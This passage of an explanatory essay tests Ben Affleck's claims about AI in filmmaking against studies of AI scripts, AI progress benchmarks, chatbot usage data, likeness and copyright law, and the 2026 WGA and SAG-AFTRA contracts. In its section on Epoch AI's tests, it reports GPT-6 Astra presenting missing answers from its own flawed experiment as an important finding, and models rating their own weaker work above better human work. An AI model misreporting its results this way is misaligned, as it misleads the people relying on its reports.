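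Lei and colleagues say that their system reached about 83 percent of human quality, but they got this figure by dividing the system's average score by the human average, and nothing shows that each point on the scale is worth the same. More modestly, they think the scenes are good enough to serve as first drafts for professional writers to refine. Jonterri Gadson feared almost exactly this arrangement during the 2023 strike, and it requires only that AI be fairly good. The models had a lot of help, since they received an outline of each scene, the earlier events and descriptions of the characters.

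Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, tried a similar approach with microdramas, which AI should write well if the writers' argument is right. They reduced professional scripts to outlines and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the episodes from them. AI agents compared the results with the originals and turned the differences into written rules, which Claude consulted the next time. One rule is that a microdrama is "an emotion-delivery machine, not a work of storytelling art". Others are to start at the height of a conflict and to cut to black straight after a revelation.

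Five people then compared scripts for episodes not used in the training. They preferred the human script in 47 judgements and the script Claude had written with the rules in 21, with 7 ties. When Claude wrote without the rules, they preferred the human script by 57 to 9. Readers who preferred the human scripts complained most often about the AI dialogue, which they said sounded "too literary" or "not like real speech".

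Two of the five readers co-wrote the paper, and they were harder on their own system than the three outside practitioners were. They chose the human scripts 24 times and the AI ones 5 times, while the outside practitioners chose the human scripts 23 times and the AI ones 16 times. The one professional screenwriter among the outsiders preferred the AI script in 9 of her 15 comparisons, usually because it had a stronger hook or more plot. Her choices count against the assumption that professionals will always prefer human scripts, though she is only one reader and any two readers agreed just 52 percent of the time.

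So people still write better scenes than AI, even in a formula-driven genre, but the gap is smaller than Affleck's "really shitty" suggests. Both tests began with outlines, so they show more about writing scenes than about inventing stories. None of these researchers asked professionals to read a complete feature screenplay that a model had plotted by itself, which would be the fairest test of his claim about whole films.

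### Whether meaning needs an author

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their 28 writers and told them they had sometimes preferred AI writing to their colleagues' work. One was "pretty horrified". Another worried about having looked mainly for readability and passed over something newer. Many came to think that the value of writing lay less in its polish than in the process and intention behind it.

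The writers changed their standard only after AI had met the old one, but this isn't necessarily unfair, because people often discover what they value only when they are about to lose it. The writers' answer also shows that Affleck's claim is ambiguous, since "meaningful" may describe a text or something that a person does by writing it.

The best argument for judging a story only by its text is that readers can find meaning in it without knowing who or what wrote it. One expert judge praised the rhythm of a passage about a missing woman whose absence "became a presence of its own", without knowing that a fine-tuned model had written it. The words were the same after their source was revealed. Readers also find meaning in old ballads whose authors are unknown, and in novels whose authors never explained themselves. If a story helps somebody understand grief, it seems odd to call it meaningless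 because of how it was made, since readers could then never tell from reading whether a story meant anything.

The best argument for requiring an author compares stories to a letter of condolence. Suppose that a widow treasures a letter from an old friend, then learns that an automatic service sent it and that the friend never knew of the death. The words are the same, but she has lost something real, because the letter mattered to her as a sign that somebody had thought about her husband. Stories can matter in the same way, as one person's account of what something was like. Damon made the same point about Dwayne Johnson's hospital scene. Even an anonymous ballad fits the argument, because we know that somebody made it. On this view, the feeling in the passage about the missing woman came from Marilynne Robinson, whose books the model had learned to imitate.

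The argument from authorship seems stronger for memoirs and letters than for thrillers, which few people read as personal testimony. It also leaves room for writers to use AI. A writer who asks a chatbot for ten versions of a speech, keeps one and rewrites it until it expresses what she wants surely means the final version. The same is true of Affleck's writer with the delayed letter. But a producer who approves an AI draft could say he means it too, so the argument doesn't guarantee screenwriters a job.

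If meaning requires a human author, Affleck's claim is true by definition, however good the software becomes, and it can't help predict what studios will be able to buy. He probably intended a prediction about the texts themselves, because he called meaningful AI writing unlikely, not impossible, and his reason was that the text comes out average. That prediction already looks doubtful for a single page of prose, if we trust expert readers to recognise meaning, but it is still plausible for a complete screenplay.

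Whichever side is right about meaning, people judge writing differently when they know that AI produced it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon hid the source of every passage because earlier research had found this effect. Film audiences can usually find out who wrote what they are watching, so a studio can't assume that an AI script that wins a blind test will be as well received when viewers know its origin.

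## Whether AI progress has levelled off

Affleck's doubts about AI-made films depend partly on his forecast that the software will not improve much. He supported that forecast with two figures comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.

### 25 percent better at four times the cost

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. As Siegler pointed out, these are models that run inside ChatGPT. How much better GPT-5 is depends on the test and on how you calculate the improvement. Suppose GPT-4 scores 72 out of 100 on an exam and GPT-5 scores 90. The score has risen by 25 percent, but the number of mistakes has fallen by 64 percent. The percentage gain can be very large on a test that the older model nearly always failed. For example, Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8 percent of the real programming problems in SWE-bench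 Verified, while GPT-5 solved 65 percent.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the programming tasks that a model completes half the time, which makes it easier to compare models released years apart. According to Obsolete, this was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and more than two hours for GPT-5. The figure grew about 33-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and at least 25-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, over periods of similar length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found dramatic gains from each model to the next on the tests that people cared about at the time.

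None of these comparisons gives a figure close to 25 percent. Affleck may have had in mind the much smaller step to GPT-5 from the models OpenAI released just before it. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) that GPT-5 was marginally better than previous models at some things and worse at others. People who had tried each new release saw only a modest improvement, even though the step from GPT-4 straight to GPT-5 would have looked large.

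His "four times" figure is just as hard to trace. It could refer to training the model or to answering a question, and outsiders have to estimate both. Chang reported in DigiTimes that a laboratory at the University of Rhode Island estimated that an average GPT-5 query uses 18.35 watt-hours and a GPT-4 query 2.12, a ratio of nearly nine. But Epoch AI estimated only about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, a later and more efficient version of GPT-4. These estimates are so rough that fourfold is only a reasonable guess.

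Affleck was right that it would be "really expensive" to make AI better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company would spend "trillions of dollars" on building data centres (Fortune, 2025). But using a model costs too little to stop a studio from trying it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of output for its latest model, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A 20,000-word screenplay is about 27,000 tokens, so a draft would cost about a dollar, or several dollars if the model reasons at length first.

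### A flattening curve

Many informed people shared Affleck's view that progress was slowing. The computer scientist David Bader said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that "the improvements are slowing down". The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* asked in its subtitle whether AI had "just plateaued". Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* cited a survey in which 475 AI researchers concluded that the current approach was very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But AI could still improve for years without reaching that goal.

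There was already good evidence that AI progress had not levelled off. METR had found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024 and 2025. On 14 January 2026, just before the clip of Affleck spread, a researcher who later joined METR published forecasts for the year. Within weeks, the researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the software engineering forecasts felt "much too conservative".

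Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of curve best describes AI progress. It fitted eight kinds to the older results on each of four measures of AI ability, then checked which best predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Most of the curves could bend only upwards, but two could bend either way, so they could have detected a slowdown.

Two straight lines fitted three of the four measures best, with the newer line rising two to three times as fast as the older one. The newer line covers reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through intermediate steps before they answer. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so progress on that test continued at a steady rate.

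Epoch AI also combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 in November. The best score therefore rose by at most 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and by 24 in the 15 months after it. Scores on the index have clearly not levelled off, though the points have no natural size, so Fable's score does not mean it is 16 percent better than GPT-5.

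These gains took a great deal of hardware. Bogaart and colleagues also reported that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each further gain requires a multiple of the previous investment, returns are diminishing in the sense Affleck meant. Progress would level off if companies stopped investing or stopped finding more efficient methods, but neither has happened so far.

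### The record since January

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison over time, and it covers work closer to film production than most AI tests do. It uses 240 real projects that freelancers supplied from fields such as animation, video, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

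In October 2025, three months before the interview, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the index's projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21 percent. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent means going from about 6 successes to about 95. Fable still fails on more than half of the projects, and the index leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, although dealing with other people is much of a screenwriter's job.

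In mathematics, AI went from solving set problems to helping with research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that lets a computer check every step.

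Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human help. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

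Affleck's forecast of a plateau was therefore wrong for 2026. He did say that AI would "get better", but improvement on this scale is hard to reconcile with levelling off.

### Judgement at work

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are more favourable to Affleck's view. The group gave models some of its employees' regular jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the job over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65 percent. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement.

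In one failure, Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic to match, but it crammed in too much information, whereas the human designer produced a clean, simple chart. In another, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues stressed that somebody would have had to reject or revise every one of these pieces of work.

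*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. But the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

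In 2024, Affleck defined art as "knowing when to stop". Some of the best models of late 2026 showed the faults he predicted, though in research reports rather than films. They stopped too early, after a first attempt, or couldn't tell which version to keep because they rated their own weaker work higher. But the scores are also rising. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

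### Whether writing kept up

Epoch AI cautioned that its three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Developers use such checks to train reasoning models. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times without a person reading the attempts.

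No program can mark a love scene in the same way, so a developer needs human raters or another model that imitates them. Raters often disagree, as the readers of AI microdrama scripts did. If one draft is better than another and each rater picks it 60 percent of the time, a majority vote would need about 65 independent raters to pick the better draft 95 percent of the time, whereas a program can verify a calculation with a single check. Because raters like familiar text, even a clear majority may push a model towards ordinary writing.

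How well a model writes also depends on what its company chooses to work on. At an online meeting with developers in late January 2026, shortly after Affleck's interview, Altman admitted that OpenAI had got the writing in GPT-5.2 wrong. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and promised that later versions would write better. His opinion of ChatGPT's prose was thus close to Affleck's, but he attributed the problem to neglect, which a company can correct, while Affleck had blamed the nature of the software.

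There is little evidence on whether AI writing has improved since then. The experiments on AI stories and scripts used different models, tasks and judges, so their results don't form a trend. Thennal and Hatzel's results even suggest that stronger models can produce less varied output.

Experienced users have mixed opinions of Fable 5.2. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recommends it for very difficult tasks but finds the less powerful Opus 5.5 "actively better" for editing (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). He also notes that Opus kept a lead on two tests in which a judge rates the finished work. Mollick was more impressed (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He asked Fable for the most striking thing it could make, and found creativity and judgement in the resulting video, including its twist ending. He still calls such models "jagged" because they match experts at many tasks but fall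 well behind them at others.

AI is improving at skills that only people can assess, as well as at checkable ones. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge each piece of work as a whole, because Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. Fable's score of 41.3 percent therefore partly reflects gains in skills that need human judgment to assess. A freelance design only has to satisfy one client, though, and doesn't have to hold an audience for two hours as a film does. We can learn very little about whether AI will hold a film audience from its progress in mathematics, and somewhat more from its progress on paid creative work.

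### What people use chatbots for

Affleck's claim that the vast majority of people use AI as a companion conflicted with good evidence when he made it. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. It found that 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were about games and role play. Most of the rest were requests for practical advice, information or help with writing.

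The study counted messages rather than people, so someone who asks thirty practical questions a week and has one talk about a break-up would add little to the measured use of AI for company. It also left out users who gave their age as under 18 and apps designed for companionship, so it may understate this use. But these gaps would have to be huge to turn 2 percent into a vast majority. OpenAI has an interest in making its product look useful, though the figures for companionship are so low that correcting for a modest bias would not support Affleck's claim.

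He was right that people were upset to lose the older model. According to Newport's article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users quickly signed a petition to get it back. About 700 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so roughly one user in 175,000 signed. Many others may have agreed with them, but some of those people could have missed the old model's style in ordinary work.

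Affleck was closer to the truth when he said that little of this use was for work, since Chatterji and colleagues classed more than 70 percent of messages as unrelated to paid work. Those messages can still have value, for example when someone gets help with a tax form or a child's homework. When people used ChatGPT for work, they used it most for writing, and about two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or comment on text that the user supplied. This is much like the modest help with a script that Affleck had recommended to writers.

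Stewart reported in October 2026 that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that biologists widely use language models to review research, write and code. Neither finding measures how much people use chatbots for companionship, but both make it harder to argue that chatbots have no productive use.

### Who gains from the forecasts

Affleck's point about companies that need investors is a good reason to give their predictions less weight, but it doesn't make the outcome they predict less likely than it was before they predicted it. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that the next model will be three times as good. If its maker would promise this whether or not it was true, the promise isn't evidence either way, and the chance is still 30 percent.

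The motive can't settle the question, because two OpenAI executives had the same interest in being believed and Altman's statement has held up much better than Greg Brockman's. In August 2025 Altman said that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the hardware to offer them widely, Fortune reported. He was trying to justify enormous spending, yet OpenAI was selling much stronger models about a year later. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman, its president, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). Astra's success rate of about 21 percent on freelance projects is far below "most".

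Affleck's stake in InterPositive doesn't determine whether he was right. His claim that AI progress had levelled off was wrong because models kept improving, and academics with no film software to sell had made the same mistake in 2025. His doubts about AI's taste have held up better, and Hong found faults in the models' judgement that support them.

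## Whether law and union contracts protect writers and actors

Affleck expected existing law and the guilds to protect people from AI. He gave the example of someone selling Rogan's picture. In that case, Rogan is famous, he never licensed the picture, and it is obvious whom to sue. Harder cases usually lack at least one of these features.

### What the right of publicity covers

Affleck was describing the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, image or voice. In the US, it comes mainly from state law. In California, for example, people can sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising without consent, and can claim the profits from that use as well as their own losses.

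Courts have applied the right to imitations as well as photographs. When Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue. Four years later the same court let Vanna White, who turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig beside a similar board. An inexact imitation can therefore violate the right, but only if it calls a particular person to mind.

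Because of that requirement, likeness law doesn't cover Tilly Norwood. If a generator has learned from thousands of actresses and produces a face that resembles none of them, no single actress can claim the face as hers. SAG-AFTRA's complaint about "stolen performances" concerns training, which likeness law doesn't address.

The right is also weaker in films than in advertisements, because free-speech law gives film-makers considerable freedom to portray real people. Olivia de Havilland lost a California case in 2018 over the series *Feud*, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her without her permission. A court might take a harsher view of a digital replica (an AI-made copy of a real person's face, body or voice), but a producer could at least argue that free-speech law protects it.

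Finally, people can sign away their right of publicity, as an extra does by accepting a broad release on the morning of a shoot, so the right protects performers less from their employers than from strangers.

### Three states and a stalled federal bill

Several states have tried to close these gaps. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it. It also lets people sue anyone who knowingly distributes software whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of a particular person.

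Since January 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce some contract clauses that let an employer use a digital replica for work the performer would have done in person. A clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. This helps a non-union extra who signed a vague release, but a union extra has to rely on the union's contract. California also requires the estate's consent for most digital replicas of dead performers in films.

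Of these rules, only New York's covers characters like Norwood. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose when an ad contains a synthetic performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. An advertiser can still save an actor's fee by using an AI character, as long as the ad includes a line of text disclosing it. Trailers for films with synthetic performers are generally exempt.

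The US Copyright Office concluded in July 2024 that this patchwork was inadequate and that Congress should pass a federal law. The NO FAKES bill is the main attempt at one. S&P Global (2026) reported that it would create a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness, and make platforms liable if they host a replica knowing that the person hadn't consented. The bill's rules on licences may matter more to working actors. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the adult entertainment industry's trade group, a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. This would prevent companies from owning an extra's digital rights forever, which Rogan had feared. But the bill covers only recreations of a specific person, so it wouldn't apply to Norwood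 either.

The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in May 2026 was the fourth in roughly three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reports on an open letter from the union's members supporting the bill. Their support suggests they don't think existing law already gives them the protections it proposes.

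The main objection to the bill concerns free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real harms to privacy. Even if the bill exempts parody, a platform may well remove a lawful parody to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He asked whether it might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI images that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called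 the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What a watermark can prove

Affleck also put some faith in watermarks. A developer can build an invisible but detectable pattern into every image its software makes. A camera or editing program can also attach a signed record of where a file came from. Either could help Rogan show that a picture of him is fake, but neither shows whether he agreed to it or stops anybody from making it. A picture without a watermark may still be fake, because heavy editing can damage the pattern and someone who runs an open model at home can switch it off. A screenshot discards the signed record.

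Text can carry a watermark too, which might help a writer who suspects that a producer's draft came from a chatbot. In one method, the software secretly divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step and nudges the model towards one of them. An unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens will have about 100 from the favoured half. If a passage has 140, the odds against that happening by chance are many millions to one.

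If someone then rewrites three-quarters of that passage, about 110 tokens will come from the favoured half. An ordinary passage has that many about one time in eleven, so the test proves little. But in a 27,000-token screenplay, the same rewriting would leave about 14,850 favoured tokens. An ordinary screenplay would have about 13,500, and chance almost never produces a gap that large. So the watermark could survive heavy rewriting of an AI draft, as long as the chatbot's developer put one in and lets the writer use the detector.

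### Why writers depend on copyright

Likeness law gives screenwriters very little protection. It covers their names, so a studio couldn't sell a chatbot's script as the work of Billy Ray. But it doesn't protect a way of writing dialogue as it does a face or a voice, and writers' complaints about training and imitation fall under copyright law.

Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, not its ideas or style. In 1930 the playwright Anne Nichols lost a case against Universal over a film that, like her play *Abie's Irish Rose*, was about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a play can be described in more and more general terms until the description is only an idea, which anyone may use. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that supplies a story about a lonely taxi driver planning an assassination has taken only an idea from Paul Schrader's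 *Taxi Driver*. If it reproduced pages of his dialogue, it would probably infringe copyright.

Schrader's requests for film ideas in the manner of Bergman or Spielberg were therefore unlikely to break any law. A model that writes new scenes in an author's voice doesn't necessarily infringe copyright either, however well it imitates that voice. A law that stopped software from imitating Schrader would presumably also stop film students from doing so. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether a new law should protect artistic style and advised against it.

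A studio usually owns the copyright in an American script, so even if an AI developer infringes it, the studio decides whether to sue and collects any damages. Disney and Universal sued the AI image company Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, but if the studios win, the films' writers won't necessarily get any of the money.

One part of copyright law favours writers. US law requires a human author, and the Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone don't generally make the user the author of the output. A studio that films an unedited AI script may therefore have no claim against a rival that copies the dialogue. This gives studios a good reason to keep a writer on every project. But a studio could meet the requirement, at least for the important parts of the script, by hiring someone to rewrite an AI draft, and many writers fear being left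 with only that job.

### The court cases on training

Developers argue that training is fair use. US courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Trial judges issued three important rulings in 2025.

The first ruling, in February, went against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The tool wasn't generative AI, and Ross appealed.

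In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' claims over the pirated copies. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it would owe nothing more.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. The two judges disagreed about competition from AI books. Alsup had likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child can't turn out countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He thought a flood of AI books could damage the market for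 human writing even if none of them copied a single sentence, and that in many cases this damage would make the training unlawful.

Of the arguments in these rulings, Chhabria's comes closest to what screenwriters fear. It would be easiest to prove for formulaic work, such as microdramas, where AI output is already enormous. But a screenwriter who doesn't own the script can't bring the claim. Courts were still considering the question in October 2026, when the WGA filed its briefs supporting *The New York Times*.

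### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America has obtained by contract some protections that copyright doesn't give its members. Its 2023 agreement has an article on generative AI, and the guild says the 2026 agreement preserves all of that article's protections.

| Subject | What the studio accepts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | AI is not a "writer", and its text is not "literary material" | The studio may still generate drafts |
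| Credit and pay | Unpublished AI text can't reduce the credit or fee of a writer who works from it | AI text that somebody has already published |
| Disclosure | It must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI | Writers may be unable to check |
| Writers' own use | It can't make a writer use AI, though a writer may do so with its consent | Tighter deadlines can put pressure on writers to use it |
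| Training | The guild may still argue that training on scripts breaks the contract or the law | The contract neither bans training nor sets a price for it |
| Information | It must meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI | The talks can be confidential and needn't lead to anything |

Under the union contract, a chatbot's draft counts as having no author, so a writer who reworks it can receive sole credit, whereas reworking a human's draft might have meant sharing credit. The writer can also keep "separated rights", such as the right to publish a novel based on an original script. But it is harder to catch a producer who reads an AI draft in private and passes on its plot as spoken notes.

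The guild also has a minimum staffing rule, which doesn't mention AI. On many television series, studios must employ at least two writers besides the showrunner (the writer in charge) during production, however much AI speeds up the work. Feature films have no equivalent rule.

Under the 2026 agreement, studios must also notify the guild of AI training licences and discuss them on request. This applies only to licences that the studio is paid for, that go to a "non-affiliated third party" and that are for training a "public-facing commercially available" system to create new outputs (WGA, 2026). A studio therefore doesn't have to give notice if it trains its own model on its own scripts or gives them to a sister company. These exceptions could become important because Netflix now owns an AI developer, InterPositive, although InterPositive's models are trained on footage rather than scripts.

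The talks about a licence will cover "remuneration, if any", so writers may get nothing. The guild had wanted a share of the licensing money, but the studios replied that there was nothing to share yet. In TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, people familiar with the negotiations said no studio was about to sign such a licence. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently collapsed when OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, and this also influenced the negotiations.

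The studios had a point, because it is hard to set a fair price for licences nobody is buying. But the contract lasts until May 2030, and if a market appears before then, the first studio to sell will set the terms and the guild will only be able to ask for a meeting. The guild had also needed its bargaining power for its health plan, which was more urgent. The plan had lost $122 million in two years, and the new contract brings it $321 million. Writers may reasonably have cared more about that than about a share of income from licences that didn't exist.

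### The actors' contract

SAG-AFTRA's members approved a four-year contract on 4 June 2026. About 19 percent of eligible members voted, and more than 90 percent of voters were in favour (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

The new terms on digital replicas mostly fix weaknesses in the 2023 contract, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains. Producers can now build a replica from film footage without scanning anybody, so the contract protects those replicas in the same way as scanned ones. From July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. If an actor supplies a replica made elsewhere, the producer must pay at least an actor's daily minimum.

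Another change closes a loophole in the 2023 contract, which let producers alter a performance digitally without fresh consent if they stayed within what was "scripted". A producer could have written new pages during editing, had the actor's digital replica speak them and pointed to those pages as the script. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day of filming the scene.

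The contract also bars producers from using replicas during a strike if they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, producers might have kept using replicas of striking actors, which would have weakened strikes, the union's main source of power.

Synthetic performers are harder to control because there is no real person whose consent a producer needs. Since 2023, producers have had to notify the union and bargain before using one. SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask in 2026 for a "Tilly tax", which would require a producer who used a synthetic performer to pay the equivalent of a union actor's wage into a fund. This would have removed much of the financial reason for replacing an actor. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the idea was a non-starter because the studios regard synthetic performers as hypothetical and dislike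 writing rules for technology they haven't used.

The two sides agreed on a test instead. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value by comparison with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If a producer breaks the agreement, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage an actor would have earned.

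The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually talk about stunts that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, or about characters who are themselves artificial. He thinks the comparison with replicas will rule out many of these uses, because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, and a real actor gets paid for it. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees the vagueness as an advantage because the two sides can work out the rules on real projects and write firmer ones into the next contract.

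### Casting a hotel receptionist

Suppose a studio is making a thriller with a hotel receptionist who has ten lines. An actor would earn $3,000 for the part, and the producer wants to generate the character with AI instead.

The rule applies to a "Synthetic," which the contract defines as a character made with generative AI for a role in which the producer has hired no human performer. The character must give the clear impression of being a human performer, but must not resemble an identifiable actor or be voiced by a person. This receptionist qualifies. She apparently wouldn't if the producer hired an actor to read her lines. The same exception would seem to cover the characters in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, since people voiced them all. Hiring a voice actor could become an easy way to avoid the rule, though at least one performer would be paid.

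The producer must then notify the union and bargain, which Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month if the case goes to arbitration. The producer would probably lose, because any competent actor can play a receptionist checking in a guest, and a lower wage bill saves the studio money without adding value to the film.

If the hotel were in the future and its receptionist were a machine whose invented face changed with every guest, the case would be much stronger, because the character herself would be artificial. The union could still reply that an actor could play her, with software altering the actor's face between guests. An arbitrator might agree with either side.

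Under the Tilly tax, the producer would have paid $3,000 every time, which would have cancelled out the saved wage. Under the contract, the deterrent depends on how likely the producer is to lose and how large the award is. If the producer has an even chance of losing, the award must exceed $6,000 to outweigh the saved wage, leaving aside legal fees and delay. The contract permits an award that large but sets no minimum.

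For a small part, a month's wait would probably put the producer off whatever the award. For a leading role that would cost $5 million, the studio might think the saving worth a month's delay and the risk of losing. The test therefore seems to protect actors in small parts better than stars, although a star's name helps to sell a film and an unknown synthetic performer's can't yet. Crabtree-Ireland argues that a company's uncertainty about the outcome "is itself a deterrent". That is plausible while studios have little interest in synthetic performers, but the first few arbitration decisions will remove some of the uncertainty, and they could go against the union.

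### Who falls outside

The contracts bind only companies that sign them. An independent AI studio that hasn't signed can cast a synthetic performer in every role without telling SAG-AFTRA. Neither guild can do much about a film made abroad by a foreign company, such as *Sanxingdui*, or about one person using a video generator. Ruairi Robinson's generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, for example, is a matter for likeness and copyright law.

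Microdramas are also mostly outside the standard union terms, even when a big studio makes them. According to the Association of Talent Agents, studios making them today can negotiate actors' rates freely and don't have to follow all the usual terms. If studios begin making them on more than an experimental scale, SAG-AFTRA may ask to discuss standard terms, and if those talks fail, it may publish advice for actors negotiating on their own. This leaves the union in a weak position in the part of the business where AI has spread fastest.

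Many other film workers have separate unions or none. The Animation Guild, not the WGA, represents the writers of many animated features, and neither the WGA nor SAG-AFTRA bargains for visual effects artists. Neither guild protects the 500 people in Singapore whom Affleck mentioned to Rogan, and laws about names and likenesses don't help workers whose faces never appear on screen.

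## Whether cheaper production costs jobs

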